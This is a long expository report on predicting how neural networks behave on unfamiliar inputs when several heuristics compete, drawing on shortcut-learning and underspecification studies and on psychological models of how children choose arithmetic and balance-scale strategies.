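# Predicting how neural networks behave on new inputs when they rely on several competing heuristics

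## The forecasting problem

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs on a large set of examples match the outputs its builders want. Training does not directly constrain how the network produces those outputs, and for most tasks several procedures give the same answers on all the training examples but different answers elsewhere. A network can contain more than one of these procedures. Predicting its behaviour on an unfamiliar input therefore requires working out which procedure will determine the output, or how much each will contribute.

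Hospitals face this problem when they run networks on scans from machines that the developers never saw. A language model that refuses every dangerous request in a test set may be responding to what the requests would lead to or only to a few alarming words, and nobody learns which until someone makes a dangerous request in bland language.

In this report, a strategy is any procedure, exact or approximate, that takes an input to an output. A heuristic is a strategy that uses only part of the relevant information and is often but not always right. The term comes from psychology, where *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as processes that "ignore part of the information" and treats their accuracy as something to measure, since ignoring information does not always reduce accuracy. In-distribution inputs are of the same kind as the training data, while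 out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from it systematically. A diagnostic input is one on which the candidate strategies give different answers, so the output shows which one the network used.

### Why good test scores leave the question open

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. All three pass the usual check in machine learning, which tests the network on a randomly held-out part of the data. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to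 use location.

Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut because it does well on standard tests and fails when conditions change. More testing of the same kind does not expose it, because a random split leaves the shortcut equally present in the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point in a study of fake news and sarcasm detectors, where the shortcut was text length. The stars and moons experiment does show that a network's design can help a forecaster. The network in that experiment connected every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used the location shortcut, so its design would have ruled out one of the three rules that fit the data.

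*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives a well-known example of a shortcut. A commercial image recogniser labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. These pictures are only illustrations, but the paper also reports an experiment with images from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at camera locations it knew from training and 41% wrong at new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal cut the errors to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the scenery around the animal explains only part of the gap. Lighting and the background left inside the crop may explain some of the rest.

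D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that score about equally well on held-out in-distribution data. Their simplest example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Infections initially grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow at 0.2 a day, so even a careful fit to the early curve can't distinguish them. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the ten-day illness, and under 5% at the peak of the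 two-day illness.

The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in their seed, the random number that sets a training run's initial weights or data order. They all scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the spread between copies was more than twenty times as wide, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones.

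Pairs of copies gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet images but on 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Part of that increase arises because the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right, and two wrong answers can easily differ. Another part comes from the choice of object classes, since the copies already disagreed on about a quarter of the ImageNet images in the classes that both collections share. The average ObjectNet score hardly varied from copy to copy. Someone who had tested a few copies could therefore have forecast the overall score of the next one quite closely, but would have had little idea what it would answer on about half of the individual images.

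D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older and simpler kind of failure. For example, some networks that diagnose skin cancer rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predict cancer in the training data, so any network that minimises its error on that data will use them. A forecaster can predict this fault from the data alone, and retraining will reproduce it. With underspecification, retraining with another seed may produce a different fault or none, so the forecaster has to study the particular network.

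It is less clear how much the random seed matters in large language models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed during training between models with different seeds. The probabilities first converged, then diverged sharply. They slowly reconverged in larger models, faster as size increased, but never reconverged in the smaller ones. This is some reason to expect less arbitrary variation at scale. But the measure is an average over words, and rare words converged less reliably than common ones, so two models could agree closely on average and still differ on the unusual inputs that a forecaster cares about.

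### Blend, switch and suppression

Knowing that a network uses two heuristics is not enough to predict what it will do when they conflict. For example, a hypothetical image classifier answers "cow" or "not cow" using one heuristic that responds to the animal's shape and another that responds to the background. It gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of "cow" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the "cow" logit minus the "not cow" logit. A cow's shape adds 2 to s. A field adds 3, because most of the cows in training stood in fields, and a beach subtracts 3.

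In a blend, both heuristics contribute to the same output, and their scores add up. In a switch, features of the input select one heuristic, which alone determines the output. In the third arrangement, the network suppresses a heuristic on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. Suppose here that it suppresses the background heuristic only when the background is a field.

| Arrangement | Cow in a field: s, probability of "cow" | Cow on a beach: s, probability of "cow" |
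|---|---|---|
| Blend | 2 + 3 = 5, 0.99 | 2 − 3 = −1, 0.27 |
| Switch to shape | 2, 0.88 | 2, 0.88 |
| Switch to background | 3, 0.95 | −3, 0.05 |
| Background suppressed in fields only | 2, 0.88 | 2 − 3 = −1, 0.27 |

Every arrangement outputs "cow" in the field. The confidence differs a little, but that helps only someone who already knows how strong each heuristic is, since a score of 5 could equally come from a shape heuristic that contributes 5 on its own. In fields, the suppressing network's output exactly matches the shape-only network's, and disabling its background heuristic there would not change the output. On the beach, the two networks give opposite answers.

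All of these arrangements occur in real networks. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a blend in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate computation of the last digit. It also describes a case of suppression. By default, a circuit (a group of network components that carries out a particular task) leads the model to reply that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other components that inhibit this circuit, so the model answers. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this inhibition, so the model declines. A tester who asked only about famous people would never see the declining strategy.

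The inhibition can also misfire. Asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name without knowing the answer. The technical account on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread supports the proposed mechanism with an experiment in which artificially activating the "known answer" components made the model name a sport for the nonexistent Batkin. However, those interventions had to be unusually strong, and activating the "unknown name" components did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The account concludes that only part of the mechanism has been found.

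Psychologists have tested whether people blend competing interpretations or switch between them. In *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010) played a burst of noise and flashed a light, sometimes from the same place and sometimes not, and asked people to point to each. The light is good evidence of where the sound came from if the two share a source, but a listener should ignore it if they do not. When a person averages these two interpretations, their responses mostly form one cluster, pulled towards the light, whereas picking one interpretation on each trial produces two clusters. Of the 110 people whose responses clearly fit one strategy best, 18 averaged and 10 always picked the more probable interpretation. The other 82 picked at random, choosing each interpretation roughly in proportion to how likely it was to be true.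 A forecaster can predict how often such people will choose each interpretation, but cannot confidently predict a single response.

A similar test works on the classifier, using varied scenes instead of repeated trials. If the background subtracts 1, then 2, then 3, the output falls from 0.73 to 0.50 to 0.27 if the classifier blends the cues, but stays at 0.88 if it switches to shape. The output would jump if the classifier switched cues partway through.

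### What a forecaster needs to know

A forecast requires three things: a list of the strategies the network has, what each would do on the new input, and the rule that combines them or selects among them. A mistake in any of these can make the forecast wrong.

The list of possible strategies is hard to complete because people tend to think of the ones they would use themselves. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint. A network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and to rely on how common pneumonia was there. Someone who had listed only medical signs would not have forecast its poor results at new hospitals.

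Even with a complete list of a network's strategies, we still don't know what each one does on inputs unlike those it was learned from. In the cow example, the background heuristic subtracts 3 for a beach. If it had learned only that fields favour cows, and nothing about beaches, it would add 0, and the blend would give 0.88 instead of 0.27. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows how arbitrary such behaviour can be, using small networks that learn x² from points between −3 and 3. These networks build the curve out of straight pieces, and the outermost piece continues beyond the last data point. A line that leaves the curve at x = 3 with the curve's slope at that point reaches 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Nothing in the network indicates that the input is outside the training range, because the network performs the same operation as before.

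Knowing exactly which shortcut a model uses may not be enough to recover the combining rule. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) correct a language model by editing each input so that the shortcut takes other values, then averaging the model's predictions over the edits. They prove that the best predictor free of the shortcut is a weighted average of this kind, and show that the right weights depend on the training distribution, so in general no one can recover them from the trained model and unlabelled test inputs. The paper addresses repair rather than forecasting, but a forecaster who has only the same model and inputs should expect similar trouble.

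Two networks with the same training recipe can also learn different rules. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, differing only in their random seeds, to score how similar two sentences are in meaning. The versions were about equally accurate, with correlations with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. But they relied to very different degrees on a shortcut available to all of them, which was to associate professions with gender. The correlation between a version's association of professions with women and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

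### What counts as a successful forecast

The forecaster has to state the prediction before the test, because it is easy to find a heuristic that explains almost any error afterward. The test also has to use diagnostic inputs, meaning ones for which different accounts of the classifier predict different outputs. A cow in a field is not diagnostic, since every account predicts "cow".

A forecast also has to beat the simple assumption that past behaviour will continue. For the wildlife cameras, that assumption gives an error rate of 19% at new locations, but the actual rate was 41%. A forecast of "about double" would have been much closer, though it would not have shown any knowledge of which animals the classifier would confuse. An uncertain forecaster can still be useful by assigning probabilities to the arrangements. Someone who gives equal weight to the blend, the switch to shape and the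 switch to background should put the probability of "cow" on the beach at 0.40, and a few well-chosen images would soon change that estimate.

Diagnostic inputs need to resemble the inputs the forecast is about. One popular kind puts two conflicting cues in a single picture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Networks tended to answer "elephant", and many researchers concluded that they rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that networks may follow whichever cue is more conspicuous, and in these pictures the texture also filled the background. When they instead removed one cue at a time, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with texture smoothed away, but only 28% with local shape (the outlines of small parts) scrambled. People kept 76% under the same scrambling. A forecaster who learned from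 conflict pictures that a network "uses texture" could therefore badly mispredict how it behaves on ordinary photographs with the texture blurred.

Forecasts that meet all these conditions are still uncommon. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) names predicting OOD behaviour from a network's internals as a goal for the field, and describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge. At least one small-scale attempt has clearly succeeded. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language-model-style networks on artificial tasks that several rules solve perfectly. They then used internal patterns observed only on familiar inputs to predict which rule each network would follow on OOD inputs. Disabling the components behind those patterns showed that some had been suppressing the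 rule whose use they predicted, so the forecasts were right even where the obvious causal explanation was wrong.

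## Simulation models of how children choose among strategies

Psychologists faced this forecasting problem decades ago when they studied children learning to add. A five-year-old asked for 3 + 5 may remember the answer, count up from five, or count everything out from one, and most children use several of these methods during the same period. Starting in 1984, the psychologist Robert Siegler and his colleagues wrote computer simulations that give each method a probability on each problem. Anyone can use such a strategy-choice model to work out a prediction for a sum the child has never seen, and can identify the assumptions the prediction depends on.

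### Remembering against counting

In the distribution-of-associations model, which Siegler and Jeff Shrager published in 1984, a child's memory links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong. *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) gives the example of 2 + 1. If the link to 3 has strength 0.80 and the links to all answers add up to 1.00, an attempt to remember has an 80% chance of bringing up 3. The child says the answer only if its link is stronger than a threshold called the confidence criterion. In the 1984 model, the child always tries memory first and calculates only when memory fails to produce a strong enough answer, as *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) explains.

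Suppose the criterion is 0.5 and the child tries memory at most twice. On 2 + 1, the chance of remembering 3 within two tries is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. On 3 + 5, the strengths might be 0.30 for 8, 0.25 each for 7 and 9, and 0.20 for 6. None reaches 0.5, so the child counts. Weak links lead to counting without the child having to judge how hard the problem is. The criterion also varies at random in the model (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014, *Two Plus Three Is Five*), so the same child may remember an answer one day and count it out the next.

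The model learns by strengthening the link between a problem and whatever answer the child gives, right or wrong. Counting errors can therefore turn into memory errors. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one four too few or too many and get 28 or 36, and Siegler reports that children make the same kinds of error when they answer from memory. Accurate counting builds one strong link, so the child no longer needs to count. Early mistakes need not be permanent. In Siegler's example, a simulation recovered after getting 8 of its first 10 answers to 8 × 9 wrong.

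This model predicts that a child will count when given a problem they have never seen, because the problem has no links above the criterion. But it can't predict which way of counting the child will use, and it can't account for a child who is so used to remembering answers that they try to do so on every problem.

### Records of what has worked

Siegler and Shipley's adaptive strategy choice model, or ASCM (1995), makes remembering one competitor among several. Each strategy has a strength, which depends mostly on how accurate and how fast it has been. The probability of choosing strategy s on problem p is its share of the total:

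P(s | p) = S(s, p) / [S(s₁, p) + S(s₂, p) + … + S(sₙ, p)]

Siegler gives this rule for a forerunner of ASCM in his 1988 paper and repeats it for the later models in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006). If the simulation chooses to retrieve an answer from memory but finds none above the confidence criterion, it chooses again. A newly invented strategy has no record and would almost never be chosen, so the 1988 version gives it temporary "novelty points" that fade as evidence about its performance comes in.

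Keeping records for individual problems lets the simulation learn that a generally good strategy is not the best choice for some problems. A child solving 9 + 1 needs one count when counting up from the larger number and ten when counting from one. On 5 + 5 the difference is smaller, five counts instead of ten, and young children count more slowly and less accurately when they start in the middle of the number sequence. Like children, the simulation learns to count up on 9 + 1 and, for a while, to count from one on 5 + 5.

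ASCM's forerunner had only two kinds of record for each strategy, one for all problems together and one for each individual problem. A new problem has no individual record, so only the overall record counts, and every new problem gets the same forecast. ASCM adds a third kind of record, for problems that share a feature, so its forecasts can differ between new problems with different features.

In this example, a child who has mostly practised small sums sees 24 + 3 for the first time. Remembering has an overall strength of 6 and counting up has 4. These numbers and those in the table are invented. The example multiplies each strategy's overall strength by its strength for the type of problem, as ASCM's successor does, according to Lieder and Griffiths (2017) in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*.

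| How the child groups 24 + 3 | Remembering | Counting up | Chance of trying memory first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping, overall record only | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| "Has a number above 20" | 6 × 1 = 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 0.27 |
| "Adds 3 or less" | 6 × 5 = 30 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.71 |
| Both features | 6 × 1 × 5 = 30 | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 0.38 |

The child's history is the same in every row. The forecast moves from 0.27 to 0.71 only because the child sorts problems differently, so someone who has recorded every answer the child ever gave but doesn't know how the child groups problems can't make a confident prediction. (If memory holds nothing for 24 + 3, the child will end up counting anyway, and the forecast is about what they try first.)

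Averaging the strengths instead of multiplying them would also change 0.27 to 0.47. Lieder and Griffiths also describe the model as always picking the strategy with the highest product, which would change 0.27 to 0, but Siegler's own accounts describe the choice as probabilistic.

In ASCM, the programmers supply the features. A later extension, SCADS* (Siegler and Araya, 2005), learns which ones matter. It works on problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, where a shortcut gives the answer without any arithmetic. The program records many features, including useful ones (two of the numbers are equal) and useless ones (the colour of the type). For each feature, it compares how often a strategy does unusually well when the feature is present and when it is absent. If the gap stays large for several trials, the feature starts to affect the strategy's strength.

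A learner who rarely sees problems without the feature has few to compare with the problems that have it. Siegler reports that children who had practised mainly on shortcut problems later used the shortcut more widely than children with mixed practice, including on new problems where it gives the wrong answer. SCADS* also generalised more widely after that kind of practice.

### Discovering new strategies

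ASCM can only choose among strategies that its programmers gave it. Shrager and Siegler's *SCADS* (1998) adds a way to invent new ones. As a strategy becomes automatic, it requires less attention, and the program uses the freed attention to review the steps it has just taken. It applies two rules: delete any step that repeats work already done, and if a strategy works better with its steps in a particular order, always use that order.

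Children often start adding by counting out both numbers and then the total. For 2 + 5, they count "one, two", then "one" to "five", then "one" to "seven". Cutting the repetition leaves a single count from one to seven, and eventually the child starts at five and says "six, seven". The rules that produce these shortcuts in the program also generate bad strategies, such as counting the first number twice. A filter rejects any strategy that leaves out one of the two numbers, so the program never tries it.

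The paper lists eight ways the program behaves like children. It uses varied strategies for a long time and chooses among them adaptively. It discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, without trial and error and without failing first. It initially uses a new strategy on only a narrow range of problems, then applies it more broadly after meeting challenging ones.

Those last two patterns matter most for forecasting. In an experiment that Siegler ran with Eric Jenkins, some four- and five-year-olds had discovered counting up but used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. The researchers then introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which are very hard to count from one but easy to count up. Within two sessions the figure rose to 65%, and the children kept up their progress when the problems became ordinary again. The choice rule may explain this, because success on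 the hard sums improves the overall record of counting up, which affects how often children choose it on every sum. Someone who extrapolated from the first weeks, when the children already knew the strategy, would have forecast about 15%, which is far too low.

Hansen and colleagues object that SCADS doesn't explain where its filter comes from. To reject bad ways of adding, a child would already need to understand what addition requires. They also point out that the program moves from one strategy to the next much faster than children do. Their own model has no filter and learns by reinforcement, repeating actions that lead to reward. It starts with the counting routine children learn at school and a weak tendency to keep counting, and it occasionally departs from the routine. It discovered counting up at about the same stage as the children and got 13.4% of problems wrong, compared with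 15% for the children.

The simulation, however, covered only sums up to five, learned about each sum mostly separately, and did not include the challenge problems. It therefore can't yet explain the jump from 15% to 65%, and is little help in predicting how a child would approach a new sum.

### Does familiarity guide the choice?

All of these models base the choice on how strongly an answer is stored in memory or how well a strategy has worked. Reder and Ritter (1992) proposed that people instead choose by how familiar the problem looks. In their experiment, as Schunn and colleagues describe it, adults practised 18 arithmetic problems over 200 trials. Half were two-digit multiplications and half used an invented operation, written #. To work out 52 # 34, people added the tens digits to get 8 and the units digits to get 6, multiplied these and then multiplied by 3 to get 144, and kept the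 last two digits, 44.

People had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations. Occasionally, a pair of numbers they had practised appeared with the other operation. People had never seen these problems and didn't know the answers, but they chose to retrieve as often as they did on the problems they had practised.

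Perhaps they had partly recalled a stored answer, the one to the original problem. To test this, Schunn and colleagues showed people some problems often but rarely let them answer. The experiment had 252 trials and 25 participants, 20 of whom were included in the analysis. These special problems appeared on a quarter of the trials, and five times out of seven the screen went blank right after the person chose whether to retrieve the answer. People knew the answers to these problems only 9.6% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the rest. But when people had seen both kinds of problem the same number of times, they chose to retrieve equally often on both.

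That comparison is somewhat confounded because the exposure measure included time spent studying answers. The special problems alone give better evidence. The more often people had seen one of these problems, the more likely they were to choose retrieval, but answering it more often did not make them more likely to do so and may have made them less likely.

A second experiment tested whether the effect lasts overnight. The researchers analysed data from 25 people who practised 16 problems over 300 trials and came back a day later for 204 trials with 16 new problems. The second day's trials included 24 old or new problems with the operation switched. The switch again made no difference to people's choices on problems first seen that day. The evidence is weaker for problems from the previous day. How often people had seen these problems had no significant effect on their choices in the full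 sample, and only a marginal effect after the researchers excluded seven people who almost always or almost never chose to retrieve. A person's tendency to choose retrieval for a problem on the first day did predict their choice on the second (a correlation of 0.71), but their success at retrieving the answer did not improve the prediction.

Schunn and colleagues explain these results with a model called SAC, for "source of activation confusion". Seeing 23 × 14 activates the memory entries for 23, × and 14, and each passes activation on to every problem that it belongs to. The × entry has links to so many problems that each gets very little from it, so changing the operation hardly matters. The probability of choosing to retrieve depends on the most active problem:

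P(retrieve) = N((A − T)/σ)

Here A is that problem's activation, T is the person's threshold, σ is a constant and N is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of the value in brackets. With σ = 45, as in their simulations, a problem whose activation equals the threshold gives 0.50 and one 45 units above it gives 0.84.

Schunn and colleagues argue that ASCM can't explain the first experiment, because a trial that ends before any answer gives the learner no information about the answer or about how well a strategy works, and so should leave the model's records unchanged. This objection is fair given how Siegler defined the records, but the experiments forced people to choose before they had time to remember anything. Schunn and colleagues reply that in earlier work by Reder, simply answering a question took as long as choosing a strategy and then answering, which is what we would expect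 if people normally choose a strategy first.

The two views give opposite predictions for a new problem made of familiar parts. People should calculate the answer if they go by stored answers, but wrongly trust their memory if they go by familiarity. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error about Andrej Karpathy looks similar to the second case, since a familiar name apparently switched off the model's default of declining to answer.

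### Learning what pays, or weighing the costs

Siegler's models are about arithmetic, but people also choose among strategies when making decisions. *SSL* (Rieskamp and Otto, 2006) presents strategy selection learning theory, which gives each strategy an expectancy, a number for how much reward it is expected to bring. The theory assumes that people choose strategies in proportion to these expectancies and update them from experience. *The importance of learning when making inferences* uses the theory to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people did not anticipate which strategy would succeed and had to learn it. In the other, they adapted only slowly when the environment changed, which fits the theory because new experience has to outweigh what they learned before.

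This theory does not take into account the features of the individual problem. With expectancies of 6 and 4, the probability of remembering would be 0.60 on 24 + 3 and on every other sum. Lieder and Griffiths (2015) found that this kind of learning explains how people adapt when all the problems are of one type. They also found that explaining how people adapt to a mixture of types requires a model that predicts how well each strategy will do on the current problem.

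In the 2017 version of their theory, people estimate the value of using strategy s on problem p as the expected reward minus the cost of the time it takes:

V(s, p) = E[reward | s, p] − γ · E[time | s, p]

The constant γ is the value of a second, which people estimate from how fast they have been earning rewards. They predict reward and time from the features of the problem, using weights they learn from experience. To allow exploration, the model draws a random set of weights from those that are plausible given past experience, instead of always using its best estimates. It then picks the strategy that looks best under the weights it drew.

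In the 24 + 3 example, again with invented numbers, remembering has a 10% chance of being right and takes one second, while counting up has a 90% chance and takes six. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each second subtracts 0.05, remembering scores an average of 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and counting scores 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Counting scores higher until the penalty reaches 0.16 per second, above which the child should guess from memory. So a forecaster needs to know how much of a hurry the child is in, which a record of past successes alone doesn't show.

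Lieder and Griffiths tested the theory by teaching 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists and very slow on long lists in reverse order. Merge sort takes about the same time whatever order the list is in. After 11 practice lists, people saw 18 new ones and said which method they would use. They chose merge sort 82% of the time on long, nearly reversed lists, where it is the better method.

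A general preference for merge sort could also produce that figure, so the argument depends on how choices differed between kinds of list. Lieder and Griffiths conclude that people picked the method that suited each list. Before the experiment, their simulations predicted that more than 70% of participants would do so, while the versions of SSL and SCADS they tried predicted consistent failure. They chose the design partly because it separated the theories so well. This makes it a demanding test of SSL and SCADS, but it gives little evidence of how often the theories disagree in ordinary life.

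Speed alone can explain much of the choice between strategies. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a model that chooses between counting and remembering by how long each should take, and that counts faster with practice. Adults learned sums with letters, such as A + 3 = D. Those who practised on letters with gaps between them (A, C, E) came to rely more on memory than those who practised on neighbouring letters (A, B, C), and the model reproduced this difference. Both methods were still in use at the end of training.

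### Do the models predict, or only fit?

Models like these have many adjustable parameters, and the modelers know which data they want to reproduce. Siegler acknowledges that he and his colleagues included only the mechanisms they needed to generate the children's data. SCADS* reproduced all nine patterns on its list, but the modelers had that list before they built the model. Its success shows that the mechanisms are sufficient to produce the patterns, not that children have them, and Hansen and colleagues got a broadly similar course of development from quite different mechanisms. A forecaster faces the same problem as someone choosing between D'Amour and colleagues' two epidemics from the early case counts.

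Schunn and colleagues tested how much of the fit of their model, SAC, came from its adjustable parameters. SAC has eight, six of them the same for everyone. It explained 85% of the variation in how often people chose to retrieve in Reder and Ritter's data. The researchers then shuffled each person's predictions across trials, which left the personal threshold as the only useful information. The shuffled model still explained 54%, so much of the fit came from differences in how readily each person chose to retrieve. A model in which each person's retrieval rate rose steadily over the session explained 71%. This model stood in for theories like Siegler's, but it is much cruder than ASCM, which has separate records for features and problems.

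For the first of their own experiments, they kept the six shared numbers and adjusted only the ones specific to each person. SAC explained 69% of the variation overall, and 49% on the problems that people seldom answered. This is closer to real prediction but still falls short, because they set the thresholds using the data they were trying to explain. Lieder and Griffiths's sorting experiment comes closer still, because they simulated its outcome in advance.

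The list of strategies is a harder problem than the free parameters. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern had sorted children's behaviour on problems like 18 + 5 − 5 into five strategies, but Siegler and Araya's model, SCADS*, needed only two, ordinary calculation and the shortcut. The other three patterns appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation partway through. By contrast, Hansen and colleagues' model produced a mixture of strategies that no one had reported in children. On 13% of trials, it retrieved from memory how to show the larger number on its fingers and then counted as usual, which observers might have classified as ordinary counting.

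Psychologists disagree about which strategies people use even for single-digit sums, a debate that *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (Andras and Macizo, 2026) describes as heated. One view is that fast answers come from memory, and the other, as researchers at Université Grenoble Alpes put it, is that counting becomes so fast and unconscious that it only seems like memory. These views lead to different predictions for a new sum just outside the practised range, where fast counting should still work but there should be no stored answer to recall.

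### From children to networks

Based on these models, a forecaster of networks can ask which strategies worked on the training data, how often, and on inputs with which features, and then which of those features the new input shares. A network has no table of past successes, but its training data can be used as a substitute. Studies of transformers (the design behind most language models) have used a related idea, weighting each strategy by how well it accounts for the data. As with 24 + 3, the answer will depend on which features the network uses to group inputs, and these may not be the ones a person would pick.

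The choice rule has the same mathematical form as the blend in the cow example, because multiplying strengths is equivalent to adding their logarithms. In the row for numbers above 20, the sum for remembering is ln(6/4) + ln(1/4) = −0.98, which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.98) = 0.27. But this is the probability of using a strategy, not of giving an answer, so the model uses one strategy at a time instead of blending them.

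Children use one strategy at a time more often than networks do, although even SCADS* has to let one strategy interrupt another. A network can run several heuristics in parallel and sum their results without extra computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds numbers. When a network does this, a model that has to choose a single heuristic will make the wrong prediction, however good its records are.

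Speed has no obvious counterpart in neural networks either. Children abandon counting largely because remembering is faster. In a single run through a standard network (a forward pass), every input of the same size goes through the same layers, so using a heuristic saves no time. If the network relies on one, it must be because training rewarded it or made it easy to learn. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering are a partial exception, because they can take more or fewer steps. If training penalises long answers, Lieder and Griffiths's trade-off between accuracy and time could apply to them quite directly.

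## What close observation of children shows about strategy use

To check a strategy-choice model, researchers need to know which strategy a child used on each problem. The answer alone rarely shows this, since a child who says that 3 + 5 is 8 may have counted or remembered. So psychologists choose diagnostic problems and watch the same child over many problems, noting solution times, gestures and explanations as well as answers.

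### Problems on which the rules disagree

In the balance-scale studies that Siegler began publishing in 1976, a child looks at a beam with evenly spaced pegs on each side of its centre. Each side has a stack of equal weights on one peg, and a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts which side would go down without the pin, or whether the beam would balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products, or torques. The side with the larger torque goes down.

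*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes how Siegler interviewed children about their methods for the task and proposed four rules. A child using Rule I compares only the numbers of weights. Under Rule II, the child also looks at distance, but only if the numbers are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both, and guesses when one side has more weights but the other side's weights are further out. Rule IV is the correct method, which multiplies the number of weights by their distance. Later researchers found other rules, including an addition rule, in which the child adds the two instead.

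| Left side, right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition rule | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 1, 2 on peg 1 | Left | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| 2 weights on peg 1, 2 on peg 3 | Balance | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 weights on peg 1, 1 on peg 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Right | Right |
| 5 weights on peg 1, 2 on peg 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left | Right |

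With two weights on peg 1 on the left and one on peg 3 on the right, the torques are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, so the right side goes down. A child using the addition rule compares 3 with 4 and also predicts this, even though the rule is wrong. With five weights on peg 1 on the left and two on peg 3 on the right, the torques are 5 and 6 but the sums are 6 and 5, so the addition rule predicts the wrong side. No single problem separates all five rules, but a child's answers to the whole set usually do, if there are enough problems of each type to reveal guessing.

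A total score would hide much of this. With three weights on peg 2 on the left and one on peg 3 on the right, the left side goes down, so children using Rule I or Rule II always answer correctly. According to *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015), children using Rule III should get only 33% of such problems right, because they guess among three answers. A child who has just realised that distance matters can therefore start to make more mistakes, and the child's past scores would not predict this.

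### Do children really follow separate rules?

Siegler assigned each child to the rule that best matched their answers and allowed a few mismatches. The number he allowed was arbitrary. In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas replaced this cut-off with a statistical method that looks for hidden groups of children. Each group c has its own probability of giving each answer, and the probability of a whole set of answers is

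P(answers) = Σ P(c) × P(answer 1 | c) × P(answer 2 | c) × …

where the sum runs over all the groups. Researchers fit the model with different numbers of groups and check how many the data require.

Suppose half of the children use Rule I and half use Rule II, and each child gives the other group's answer 10% of the time on problems with equal weights at unequal distances. One child answers "balance", "balance" and "right" to three of these. That sequence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under Rule I and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under Rule II, so there is a 90% chance that the child uses Rule I. The chance that the child answers "balance" on the next such problem is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This method gives a probability for the next answer even when a child doesn't follow either rule perfectly.

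Jansen and van der Maas used latent class analysis to look for hidden groups in the balance-scale answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found groups that followed rules, but some of the rules were not on Siegler's list and no group had mastered the correct one. They also analysed the answers of a small neural network that James McClelland had trained on the same task. No set of hidden groups fitted the network's answers, although its supporters had described it as acquiring rules in sudden steps.

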